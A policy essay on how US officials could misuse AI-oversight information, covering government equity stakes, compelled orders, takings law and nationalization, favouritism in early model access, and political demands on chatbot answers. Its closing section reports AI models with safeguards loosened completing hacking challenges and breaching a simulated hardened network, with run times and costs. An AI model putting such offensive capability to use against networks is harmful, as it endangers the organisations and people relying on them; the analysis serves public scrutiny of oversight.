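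Two rules might limit such stakes. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars an agency from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically allowed it. This could rule out majority stakes, but probably not a stake of a tenth of Intel. The Supreme Court also expects Congress to clearly authorise executive decisions of vast economic importance. But a company that has agreed to hand over shares is unlikely to sue. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions one lawsuit over the Intel stake, in which the plaintiffs argue that Congress had to authorise it.

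Lawyers disagree about how strong the government's legal case is for taking stakes in companies. Lawfare concluded in 2025 that the government had "colorable" (arguable) authority to take far more stakes than it had. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely ones fail. In *National Security and the New Command Economy*, law professors Eichensehr and Deeks (2026) call the administration's interventions in companies "occasionally illegal".

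A special share, often called a golden share, gives the state control over certain decisions without much ownership. In 2025 the Trump administration demanded one as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The share has no monetary value, but it gives the government a permanent say in whether U.S. Steel moves its headquarters abroad, cuts planned investment or relocates jobs. When the company later planned to stop production at its Granite City plant while still paying the workers, the administration made it keep processing steel there, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*. The government legally needed the two companies' consent to get the share, and they could have refused by abandoning the sale.

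The Pentagon bought similar powers in September 2026, when it committed $450 million to Elmet, a producer of tungsten for missiles and submarines. It received warrants (rights to buy shares later) for up to 19.9 per cent of the company. It can appoint an independent director, send an observer to board meetings, and veto certain financing and any change of control. It can also reserve all the output of the projects it funds, without declaring an emergency. If an AI developer accepted the same clause for a new data centre, the Pentagon could reserve all its computing capacity.

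China has used special shares in technology companies for several years. Press reports in 2021 said a state-backed company had bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and had appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. State-linked investors took similar stakes in Alibaba subsidiaries in 2023. The shares are in Chinese subsidiaries, so they don't give the government direct control over ByteDance's business abroad. The government could probably get most of what it wants without the shares, but a director can also tell it what the company is planning. The Pentagon's observer at Elmet is in a similar position.

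### Compelled orders, patents and copyrights

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders when he considers it necessary for national defence. Trump and Biden both used it during the pandemic, including for vaccine contracts (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined, and its managers can be imprisoned for up to a year.

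The Pentagon could most easily use an order to make an AI developer serve it first when computing capacity is short. It is much less clear that an order could make a developer change its product, as Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic do in February. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could say that it doesn't supply a Claude for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could reply that it wants the same model under a different contract. The rules also let a supplier refuse to sell something it makes only for itself and has sold to nobody for two years, which might protect a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. But the department can change these rules.

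The government has used the Act to collect information as well as to compel work. In October 2023, Biden issued an order under it that required developers to report on the training of their largest models and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether Congress renewed them in time. Congress has extended them at the last minute before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a law passed in November 2025 extended them only until the following January. A House bill, which a committee approved by 41 votes to none, would renew the powers for five years but allow Title I orders only in a declared emergency or disaster.

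The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a president can't use the current Act to seize an AI developer. An older law might allow it. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that is still in force lets the president order goods for the armed forces and, if a company refuses, take over its plant and pay compensation. Congress wrote the section with factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether an AI model's answers are "articles or materials".

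The government can also use patents and copyrights without permission. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, an owner can sue for compensation but can't get a court order to stop a federal agency, or a contractor acting with its consent, from using an invention or copying a work. The power can be useful even as a threat. During the anthrax attacks of October 2001, the health secretary suggested that he might buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government by nearly half.

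The statute is weaker against AI developers, because it excuses copying but doesn't require anyone to hand over a secret file. It doesn't cover trade secrets, and courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a training program sets without a human author choosing each number. The statute would matter more if the government already had a copy of the weights. Versions of Claude run on Pentagon systems that Anthropic can't reach, so officials could in principle keep using one after the contract ended and leave Anthropic to sue for money. There is no evidence that they have done so.

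### Forced purchase and nationalization

The leading case on whether a president can take over a company without authorization from Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers went on running them for the government. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property, but its lawyers said that process was too slow and cumbersome, and Truman relied on his constitutional powers instead.

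Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from Congress or the constitution, and pointed out that Congress had considered and rejected this kind of seizure in 1947. In a separate opinion that later courts have mostly followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he acts against its wishes, and in a "zone of twilight" when it has not spoken.

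A president who seized an AI developer today would probably be acting in the legal "twilight zone", where Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden the action, unless he could justify the seizure under the Selective Service Act or an emergency statute. If Congress debated a nationalization bill and voted it down, the companies would have a stronger case. But judges might be more sympathetic to a president trying to contain a model capable of attacking power grids than to one trying to end a pay dispute. Some judges on the D.C. Circuit have already given national security considerable weight in AI cases.

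When the steel companies won in court, Truman could return the mills he had seized eight weeks earlier. But a government that seized an AI developer's weights could copy them on the first day, and it would be very hard to check that it had deleted every copy. A similar court victory would therefore protect an AI company much less, unless a judge stopped the seizure within hours.

With authority from Congress, the government can force an owner to sell. In the 1970s Congress made Penn Central and other bankrupt railroads hand over their lines to Conrail, a new government-backed company. The lines changed hands in 1976, but Penn Central and the government argued about the price for several more years before settling for about $2.1 billion. Nationalization goes further by taking a whole company or industry. In December 1917 Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads under a wartime statute,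 and the government returned them in 1920.

The main limit on both is money. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained, so the government needn't pay extra for a model it badly wants.

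Compensation also depends on what the government takes. The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners for the customers they had lost as well as for the building and machinery, because it had taken over a working business. Officials who took only a developer's data centre might argue that they owed just the price of the buildings and chips, but they would probably owe much more if they ran the company.

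### Could the government take Anthropic at a discount?

Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock-market listing, more than 40 times the roughly $30 billion the US government had put into all its corporate stakes by October (Council on Foreign Relations figures in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*). Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might be able to pay far less than that valuation.

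If a company had 100 million shares worth $2 each, the government could take them all for $200 million, or it could take 51 per cent for $102 million and still hire and fire the directors. Many technology companies separate control from ownership, which makes control cheaper to take. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but controls 61 per cent of the votes. A nonprofit with 26 per cent of OpenAI appoints its whole board.

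Anthropic's planned structure separates control from economic value almost completely. A trust will hold a single "Class T" share, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold a "Class F" share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share carries any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. If the government held both shares, it would effectively control Anthropic, while the other shareholders would keep nearly all the economic value.

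Porcaro thinks the price would be above zero, because control is worth something, but might be well below $1.4 trillion. The rule about the owner's loss supports his argument, since the holders of the two shares would lose power but no income. The other shareholders might also have a weak claim, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and its listing documents warn that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests.

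There are good objections to Porcaro's argument. No court has valued shares like these, and judges can use another method when something has no market price. Ordinary investors would argue that they bought into a company run by its founders and a trust, and that government control destroyed much of what they paid for. Porcaro expects lawsuits and departing engineers, calls the legal approach fairly novel, and doesn't think a seizure is likely soon. His argument is strongest in an emergency, when officials might take the shares first and let the courts decide the price later.

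### When the government itself lowers the price

Suppose the state first does something that cuts the imaginary company's share price from $2 to $1.20, such as ordering it to withdraw its best model or publishing a damaging test result. Buying all the shares would then cost $120 million instead of $200 million, and buying 51 per cent would cost $61.2 million instead of $102 million.

American law corrects for some of this. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), a case about land for a reservoir, the Supreme Court said that the government can't drive down the value of property by threatening to take it and then pay the lower price. Judges therefore ignore any loss in value caused by the project the government is taking the property for. If the imaginary company's shares fell because officials had announced a plan to seize it, its owners should still get $200 million.

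When a government takes property, it doesn't have to compensate the owner for every loss it has caused. In a line of cases going back to *Danforth v. United States* (1939), the US Supreme Court has treated ordinary falls in value while a government makes up its mind as a risk of ownership. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government took a ranch that was worth more because its owners had permits to graze cattle on federal land. The Court held that the government didn't have to pay for the value those permits added. An AI developer might similarly get nothing for the part of its value that depended on federal contracts or export licences.

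The price would therefore depend on why the shares fell. If the government had ordered the withdrawal for an honest safety reason and decided on the takeover only months later, a court would probably use $1.20. If the order was the first step in the takeover, the owners could ask for $2. If a judge blamed the takeover plan for half of the fall, the price would be $1.60 a share, or $160 million. The owners would have to prove that the order was connected to the takeover, and the evidence would be in government files, possibly classified.

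A true test result is a harder case still. If a confidential evaluation showed that a model was unsafe, investors who knew this would have paid less for the company, so $1.20 may be what it was worth. An official who published the result the week before a takeover would be choosing when shareholders took a real loss. That could still be misuse if the agency had promised to keep the result confidential, but the takings rules might not help the shareholders at all.

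### What privileged information adds to a takeover

Truman needed no secret information to take over the steel mills, and the main obstacles to seizing an AI developer are legal and political. Information from oversight would help officials most in deciding when to act and what to seize. They might learn from a test result that a model had become dangerous or valuable weeks before anyone outside the company knew. They might also learn from a security report where the weights and backup copies were. Without knowing this, they could seize the wrong data centre and leave the developer with its best model.

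Much of what a government wanted from an AI developer might not belong to the developer. Anthropic rents a large part of its computing capacity from companies such as Amazon and Google, so taking over Anthropic would give the US government the company's rental contracts but not the chips. The government couldn't force the staff to stay either, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. An agency that knew which few hundred people were essential could at least prepare offers to keep them.

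Information about unreleased models could also affect the price. Suppose the shares trade at $2, but officials know from testing that the next model is a breakthrough that would raise the share price to $3. The government could save $100 million by acting before the announcement. The company would also know about the model and could prove its value in court, but outside shareholders wouldn't know and might accept too little if they settled early.

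A government that knows a company is short of cash can bargain for control of it. In September 2008 the insurer AIG told the Federal Reserve that it was about to run out of cash. The Fed offered to lend it $85 billion in return for nearly 80 per cent of the company, and AIG's board accepted. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Fed had had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because they would have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the claim, ruling that only AIG itself could sue, which its board had decided not to do. The Fed hardly misused AIG's financial information, since AIG had asked for the loan. But an agency could make a similar offer to an AI developer after learning in a safety briefing that it had only a few weeks of cash left, and would then be using information shared for another purpose.

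### Where federal ownership stands

Trump confirmed in early June 2026 that the government was discussing stakes in AI companies. He told reporters that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). For more than a year, OpenAI had discussed with White House officials the idea of donating shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic was not in talks about giving up equity, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

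By July the reported stake was 5 per cent of OpenAI. Altman said he wanted Americans to share in the gains from AI. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested that OpenAI was losing money and wanted investors to think that the government would find it customers. Both explanations could be true. No completed deal had been reported by late November.

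Anthropic chose to share its wealth without giving the state any shares. In October it promised 5 per cent of its stock, worth about $70 billion at its target valuation, to a public benefit fund that the company would own. The fund could get another 2 per cent each time the company's value grew by half, if the board agreed. The plan still needed shareholders' approval.

The wider portfolio has grown quickly. The Cato Institute, which opposes government stakes, counted 34 companies in September and 41 in November. Its *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* says that officials had only announced 22 of the 41 deals, while 15 had closed and four had partly closed. The Intel stake was worth roughly $41 billion in October, a large paper gain for taxpayers over what the government paid.

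Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, the company whose chips train most frontier models, but worried that it could expose the government to accusations of insider trading. That worry may be misplaced, because securities law appears to exempt federal agencies acting officially. But the government would still know things that other shareholders don't, because its agencies test AI models and decide on chip exports. The exemption doesn't cover officials who trade for themselves. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that accounts in the president's name began buying Intel shares in March, months after the federal stake sent the price up sharply. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage his assets in a trust.

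Congress hasn't decided whether to restrain these deals or approve them. A Senate defence bill would give the Pentagon express authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries, but would make it show congressional committees the terms of past deals. The House bill on the Defense Production Act would bar stakes of 15 per cent or more and make the government sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible, according to Legis1, a legislative news site. Neither bill is aimed at AI developers, since the Senate's list of suppliers wouldn't cover them and the House limit would still allow a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI.

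### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership argue that taxpayers paid for decades of the research behind today's models and that export controls and other policies still protect the companies. If AI replaces a large share of human work, most of the income could go to whoever owns the models. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in voting shares, along with government seats on their boards. He estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion, according to The Nation (2026). That implies a total value of about $14 trillion, ten times Anthropic's target valuation, so his estimate must include some very large companies.

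The constitutional duty to compensate owners wouldn't obviously apply to a tax. Opponents would probably argue that it was in effect a seizure, or that it was a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

The Nation argues that money is a fairly small part of the case for government ownership of AI companies, because AI may be a bubble and the shares may end up worth little. It considers the shares' voting rights more important, since they would give the government a say in what the companies build and whom they sell to. A fund like OpenAI's or Anthropic's wouldn't give the government that say.

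Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should take the AI companies without paying for them. He considers this a question of sovereignty, because the companies' own researchers say their products might kill everyone, and he thinks a few rich men shouldn't control such a thing. He doesn't want to repeat the example of France, which paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. His case for public control is stronger than his plan for achieving it. Few people would let a private company own nuclear weapons, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Defense Production Act, which he would use to take the companies, no longer contains a power to requisition property.

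In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He didn't necessarily expect literal nationalization and thought the leading companies might join more or less voluntarily, somewhat as defence contractors work for the Pentagon. As of late 2026, the government has testing agreements and a task force, and there is talk of it taking shares in AI companies, but it has no public project of this kind. Futurism quotes Altman as saying during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

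Critics reply that the state would profit from companies it regulates, and that politicians might start making decisions that engineers or safety staff should make. Whether a single national project would be safer than several private ones is a separate and harder question.

### When a takeover would be misuse

If Congress openly passed a law to take over an AI company, that would be a legitimate public choice, even if it turned out badly. Officials could properly use confidential test results to show Congress that the danger was real.

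Officials would be misusing what they learn from oversight if they published a confidential result to push down a company's share price, or seized a company over an exaggerated danger because its chief executive had criticised the president. A justified takeover can also lead to misuse later. For example, a government might take Anthropic's two controlling shares to stop a dangerous release, then use them to remove the limits on surveillance of Americans. A law that stated the takeover's purpose and set an end date, as Congress has often done with bailouts, would make such a change of purpose easier to see.

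Seizures are also the cases most likely to reach a court, because the owners have a strong reason to sue. A negotiated stake is more worrying in this respect, because the company has consented and probably nobody will sue. Suppose an official learns in a safety briefing that a developer will run out of money in March. In February, the official offers it a large contract in return for 10 per cent of its shares and a veto over its next model, and the developer agrees because it has no better offer. The official has used safety information to buy control cheaply.

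## Favouring allied firms and seeking political gain

Officials can also use what they learn about AI developers to help someone else, such as a competing developer, a favoured customer or their own party. They can distort competition by choosing who gets early access to a new model, passing one developer's secrets to another, writing a rule they know a particular company will fail to meet, or trading on news before the public hears it. The best evidence concerns early access, because the US government became involved in choosing OpenAI's customers in June 2026.

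### Who gets a new model first

A bank with early access to a strong hacking model can repair its software before criminals get a similar tool. A security company can build products on the model while its competitors wait. Whoever picks the first users therefore gives them a valuable advantage.

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Its only source, who was unnamed, said that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. No US administration had previously asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch.

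OpenAI began the limited release the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies got access. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the partners could reach the model through Amazon's cloud platform, among other routes. Two weeks earlier, Amazon had told the White House about the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and had plenty to lose when Fable went off sale, which is a reason for caution about inferring favouritism from these events.

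Accounts of the government's role in choosing the partners differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI executives told reporters that the company sent officials a list and got feedback, and that they couldn't explain how the White House made its decisions (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Sharing a list may amount to asking for approval, because a company that hopes to sell its model to everyone within weeks is unlikely to insist on a customer that officials dislike.

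On X, Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

The restrictions were short, and the public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners. Before then, CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

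On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' copy of the article, cites two people familiar with the matter. One said that future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner under Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases and called all testing and meetings voluntary. CNBC wrote that developers had made these decisions themselves until then. This is slightly oversimplified, because Anthropic had already submitted a list of 111 organisations for Mythos that spring.

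The White House is probably right that no law requires its permission. CNBC's sources may also be right about what happens in practice, because every developer saw the Commerce Department force Fable off the market in June. When OpenAI submitted its next flagship model, Astra, for review, Altman pointed out that the process wasn't mandatory and added, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, under the unpublished permanent framework, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. This would make a leak easier to trace. Axios could not establish which companies would count as "trusted partners", or whether foreign governments could qualify. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know the list or the thresholds either, and that smaller AI companies were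 unhappy about the secrecy. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September, companies were competing for a place on the list without knowing how to get one.

The large developers also gain influence from this arrangement. The law firm Linklaters (2026) notes that a developer that takes part can help choose the trusted partners and may be better placed to win federal contracts. The developer could use that influence to reward its best customers or to deny early access to a competing start-up. The partners may have to provide information in return for their places. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask them for sensitive information and continuing collaboration, so officials could learn a good deal about banks and power companies as well as AI developers.

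Nobody has shown that officials chose or rejected a partner for GPT-5.6 for political or commercial reasons. There is also some evidence that they don't simply reward supporters. The White House restricted OpenAI's model even though Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. But OpenAI didn't publish its partners' names, and the government hasn't published its criteria. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, asked "What factors are they using?" in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026).

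OpenAI shared the companies' names so that officials could check for security problems. An official who struck out a company because its owner funds Democrats would be misusing the list. The company might never find out, because it would see only that OpenAI had left it out of the preview.

### One company's data, another company's product

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading American case on a regulator using one company's data to help its competitors. Before a company can sell a pesticide, it has to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evidence about the product's safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on safety studies. When a competitor applied to sell a similar product, the EPA could consult Monsanto's studies and approve the application without asking for new ones. The competitor saved the cost of repeating the studies, even if it never saw them.

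The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it gave them to the government. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted them.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Was it a taking if the EPA used the data for a competitor? |
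|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about use or disclosure | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose trade secrets, or use them for another applicant, without the owner's consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate payment |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for some data, then use by others, who had to pay for a limited time | No |

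The agency used the same kind of studies in the same way throughout, but Monsanto had a claim only for the middle period, when the government had explicitly promised confidentiality. After 1978 the company knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell its pesticides. The justices also held that the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law against disclosure by officials, was not such a promise.

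Even where Monsanto had a claim, the Court wouldn't stop the EPA from using the data. Monsanto would have to go through the arbitration Congress had set up and, if the payment was too low, sue the government for the rest. An AI developer in the same position might be compensated years after a competitor had caught up.

The Court also accepted that sharing data could serve the public, since it spared companies from duplicating expensive research and brought products to market faster. Similar arguments could apply to AI safety. A government tester who finds a new kind of jailbreak in one developer's model should probably warn the others. But if the tester also explains how the first developer's filters eventually caught it, he is giving away research the company paid for.

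The confidentiality terms in the June 2026 order on AI testing could become a promise like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978 if the unpublished framework, or a developer's own agreement, spells out what officials may not do. Without such terms, a developer's position is closer to Monsanto's before 1972, and may be worse because the order disclaims any enforceable rights. Before signing a testing agreement, a developer should ask for a specific promise that the government won't use the developer's results to help a competitor.

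In proven cases, American officials have passed one company's secrets to another during defence procurement. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, admitted in 2004 that during negotiations over tanker aircraft she had given Boeing what she believed was another manufacturer's confidential pricing data. She later took a job at Boeing, which had also hired her daughter and her daughter's fiancé. A judge sentenced her to nine months in prison.

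There is no publicly known, proven case of a government giving one AI developer's oversight data to a competitor. CAISI has good reasons to protect companies' trust, but this kind of misuse would also be hard to detect. The competitor's next model would have better filters, which its engineers could plausibly have thought of on their own. Druyun's case came to light largely because investigators were already looking into her job at Boeing.

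### Rules drawn around a competitor's weakness

Suppose three developers' models resist 97, 93 and 88 per cent of a standard set of jailbreak attempts. A regulatory minimum of 90 per cent would keep one model off the market, and a minimum of 95 per cent would keep out two. An official who has seen the scores can choose the number that favours an allied firm instead of having to choose on the merits, and either number would sound reasonable in public.

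The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models may be vulnerable to favouritism. A participating developer whose model is just above the threshold may face the 30-day review, while a competitor just below it can launch immediately. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether there is a technical reason for where it was set. The NSA needs to test real models to set a sensible threshold, and there is no evidence that it has set one with a particular company in mind.

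The Pentagon's public requirement that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" had a similar effect. It applied to every supplier, but Hegseth imposed it after Anthropic had rejected it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. OpenAI gained from the dispute, but the Pentagon had a general argument for the clause, and it knew Anthropic's position from the negotiations, not from safety tests or incident reports.

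### How much connections are worth

The best measurements of political favouritism come from other decisions in which officials had a lot of discretion. In 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on most Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions for individual products. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, examined about 7,000 applications from publicly listed companies, of which officials approved roughly 15 per cent. It compared the decisions with the companies' political donations, allowing for other differences between applicants.

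In the study, a company that had given one standard deviation more to Republicans (a measure of how widely donations varied between companies) was about four percentage points more likely to get its exemption, and one that had given that much more to Democrats was about three points less likely. For a typical applicant, the extra Republican donations would raise the chance from about 15 to 19 per cent.

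The study was observational, and companies that donate may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as having better lawyers. But better lawyers should help Democratic donors too, and those donors did worse. The study can't show what any official was thinking, though the pattern is difficult to explain without some favouritism.

In *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that banks with political connections were more likely to get money from the federal bailout that began in 2008, and that the government's investments in them performed worse than its investments in other banks. The study comes close to testing one innocent explanation for favouring connected companies, which is that officials know more about them and can therefore choose better. If that were so, one would expect the investments in connected banks to have performed better.

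Officials choosing trusted partners for an AI model have similar discretion, and I expect connections to matter there too. Early access is also easier to give than a tariff exemption, since it costs the Treasury nothing. But the influence of connections would be much harder to prove. Trade officials published the applications and their decisions, so anyone could study them. Even if OpenAI published the names of its 20 or so partners, the list would be far too short to reveal a difference of four percentage points.

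### Officials' own money

An official who knew that the government was about to order a popular model off the market could sell shares in companies that depend on it. He could also bet on release dates in prediction markets, where people wager on future events. No such case involving AI oversight is publicly known, but one from health policy shows how it might work. David Blaszczak was a consultant who had worked for the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. A friend there told him in advance about planned payment cuts, and he passed the information to a hedge fund, whose traders bet against the companies that would lose money.

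A jury convicted Blaszczak and others in 2018. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the main convictions, ruling two to one that a regulator's confidential plans aren't "property" under the fraud laws prosecutors had used. Other laws forbid officials to trade on what they learn at work, but the ruling made such cases harder to bring.

An official's investments can also influence his advice, even if he never trades. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a written waiver. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. The White House gave him waivers for both subjects in 2025. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of related holdings, including at least $85 million of his own.

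In November 2025, the New York Times reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The figure of 449 is broad, since almost every software company now has some tie to AI.

These documents show that a senior adviser had a financial interest in the industry he was advising on, and that the White House knew and allowed it. They don't show that he used developers' confidential information or favoured any one developer. After he left the post, Sacks publicly opposed the limits on GPT-5.6, warning that the administration was deviating from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Looser rules would probably help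 his investments, but he had argued for them all along, and they would help most of the industry.

### Political demands on what models say

Politicians also have an interest in how chatbots talk about them. In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* quotes the order's ban on systems that "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and argues that Trump had created an ideological test for AI companies.

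The order covers only what the government buys, and it advises caution about regulating models sold to the public. A government can reasonably want software that doesn't lecture its staff, but officials decide what counts as neutral, and a supplier that fails to meet their standard can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing their evaluations and the standing instructions that steer a model's answers. The government therefore collects information on how each company handles political subjects, which a hostile official could search for something embarrassing.

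The same month, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, made a more direct demand. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative group reported how chatbots had answered a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Several had put Trump last, and at least one, Microsoft's, had reportedly refused to give a ranking. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers, and asked for internal records on whether they had suppressed any material to produce a curated answer.

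Bailey had no confidential information when he wrote the letters, so they don't meet the definition of misuse, but he was trying to get some. As attorney general he could sue under Missouri's consumer protection law, though he isn't known to have sued any of the four over the rankings. A company with nothing to hide might still have decided that it was cheaper to change the chatbot's answers than to search its files. If a safety regulator already held those internal records, a politician in his position might only need to ask a colleague for them.

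The more alarming possibilities are still hypothetical. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It also says one can easily imagine officials demanding changes to a model's political content before allowing its release. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it concedes that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

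A demand to change a model's political answers would probably violate the First Amendment under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, but the developer would have to prove that officials had made the demand and be willing to sue while a review was holding up its main product. A secret agreement would be difficult to detect, because developers adjust their models' answers all the time and few users would notice if a chatbot became slightly more favourable to the president.

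## Turning AI capabilities on rivals and citizens

A government can also use a model's abilities itself, against foreign states or its own population. The danger is greatest when the agency that tests a model also wants to use it. For example, an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign computers has an obvious use for a model that does this well.

### From a safety test to an operation

Misuse begins with access, and testers often get a version of the model that refuses much less. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The safeguards that ordinary customers face stopped the model at the first prompt in all 50 trials. With the settings for approved security testers, the model met no blocks and completed 34.

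On 1 December 2026 the British AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Someone planning a real attack would learn which model to use, how long to allow and how much to spend. The institute noted, among other caveats, that the safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

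Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments, while cautioning that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended network. But the centre is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic spying agency, so the result also reached an organisation that attacks networks.

When a test ends, the developer can cut off access to the model, but the testers keep their records. These may include the instructions that worked, the software that steered the model, and the attack tools it wrote. If the model attacked real software, the records may also include flaws that nobody else has found, called zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to fix them. A zero-day stays useful until someone patches it, even without access to the model that found it.

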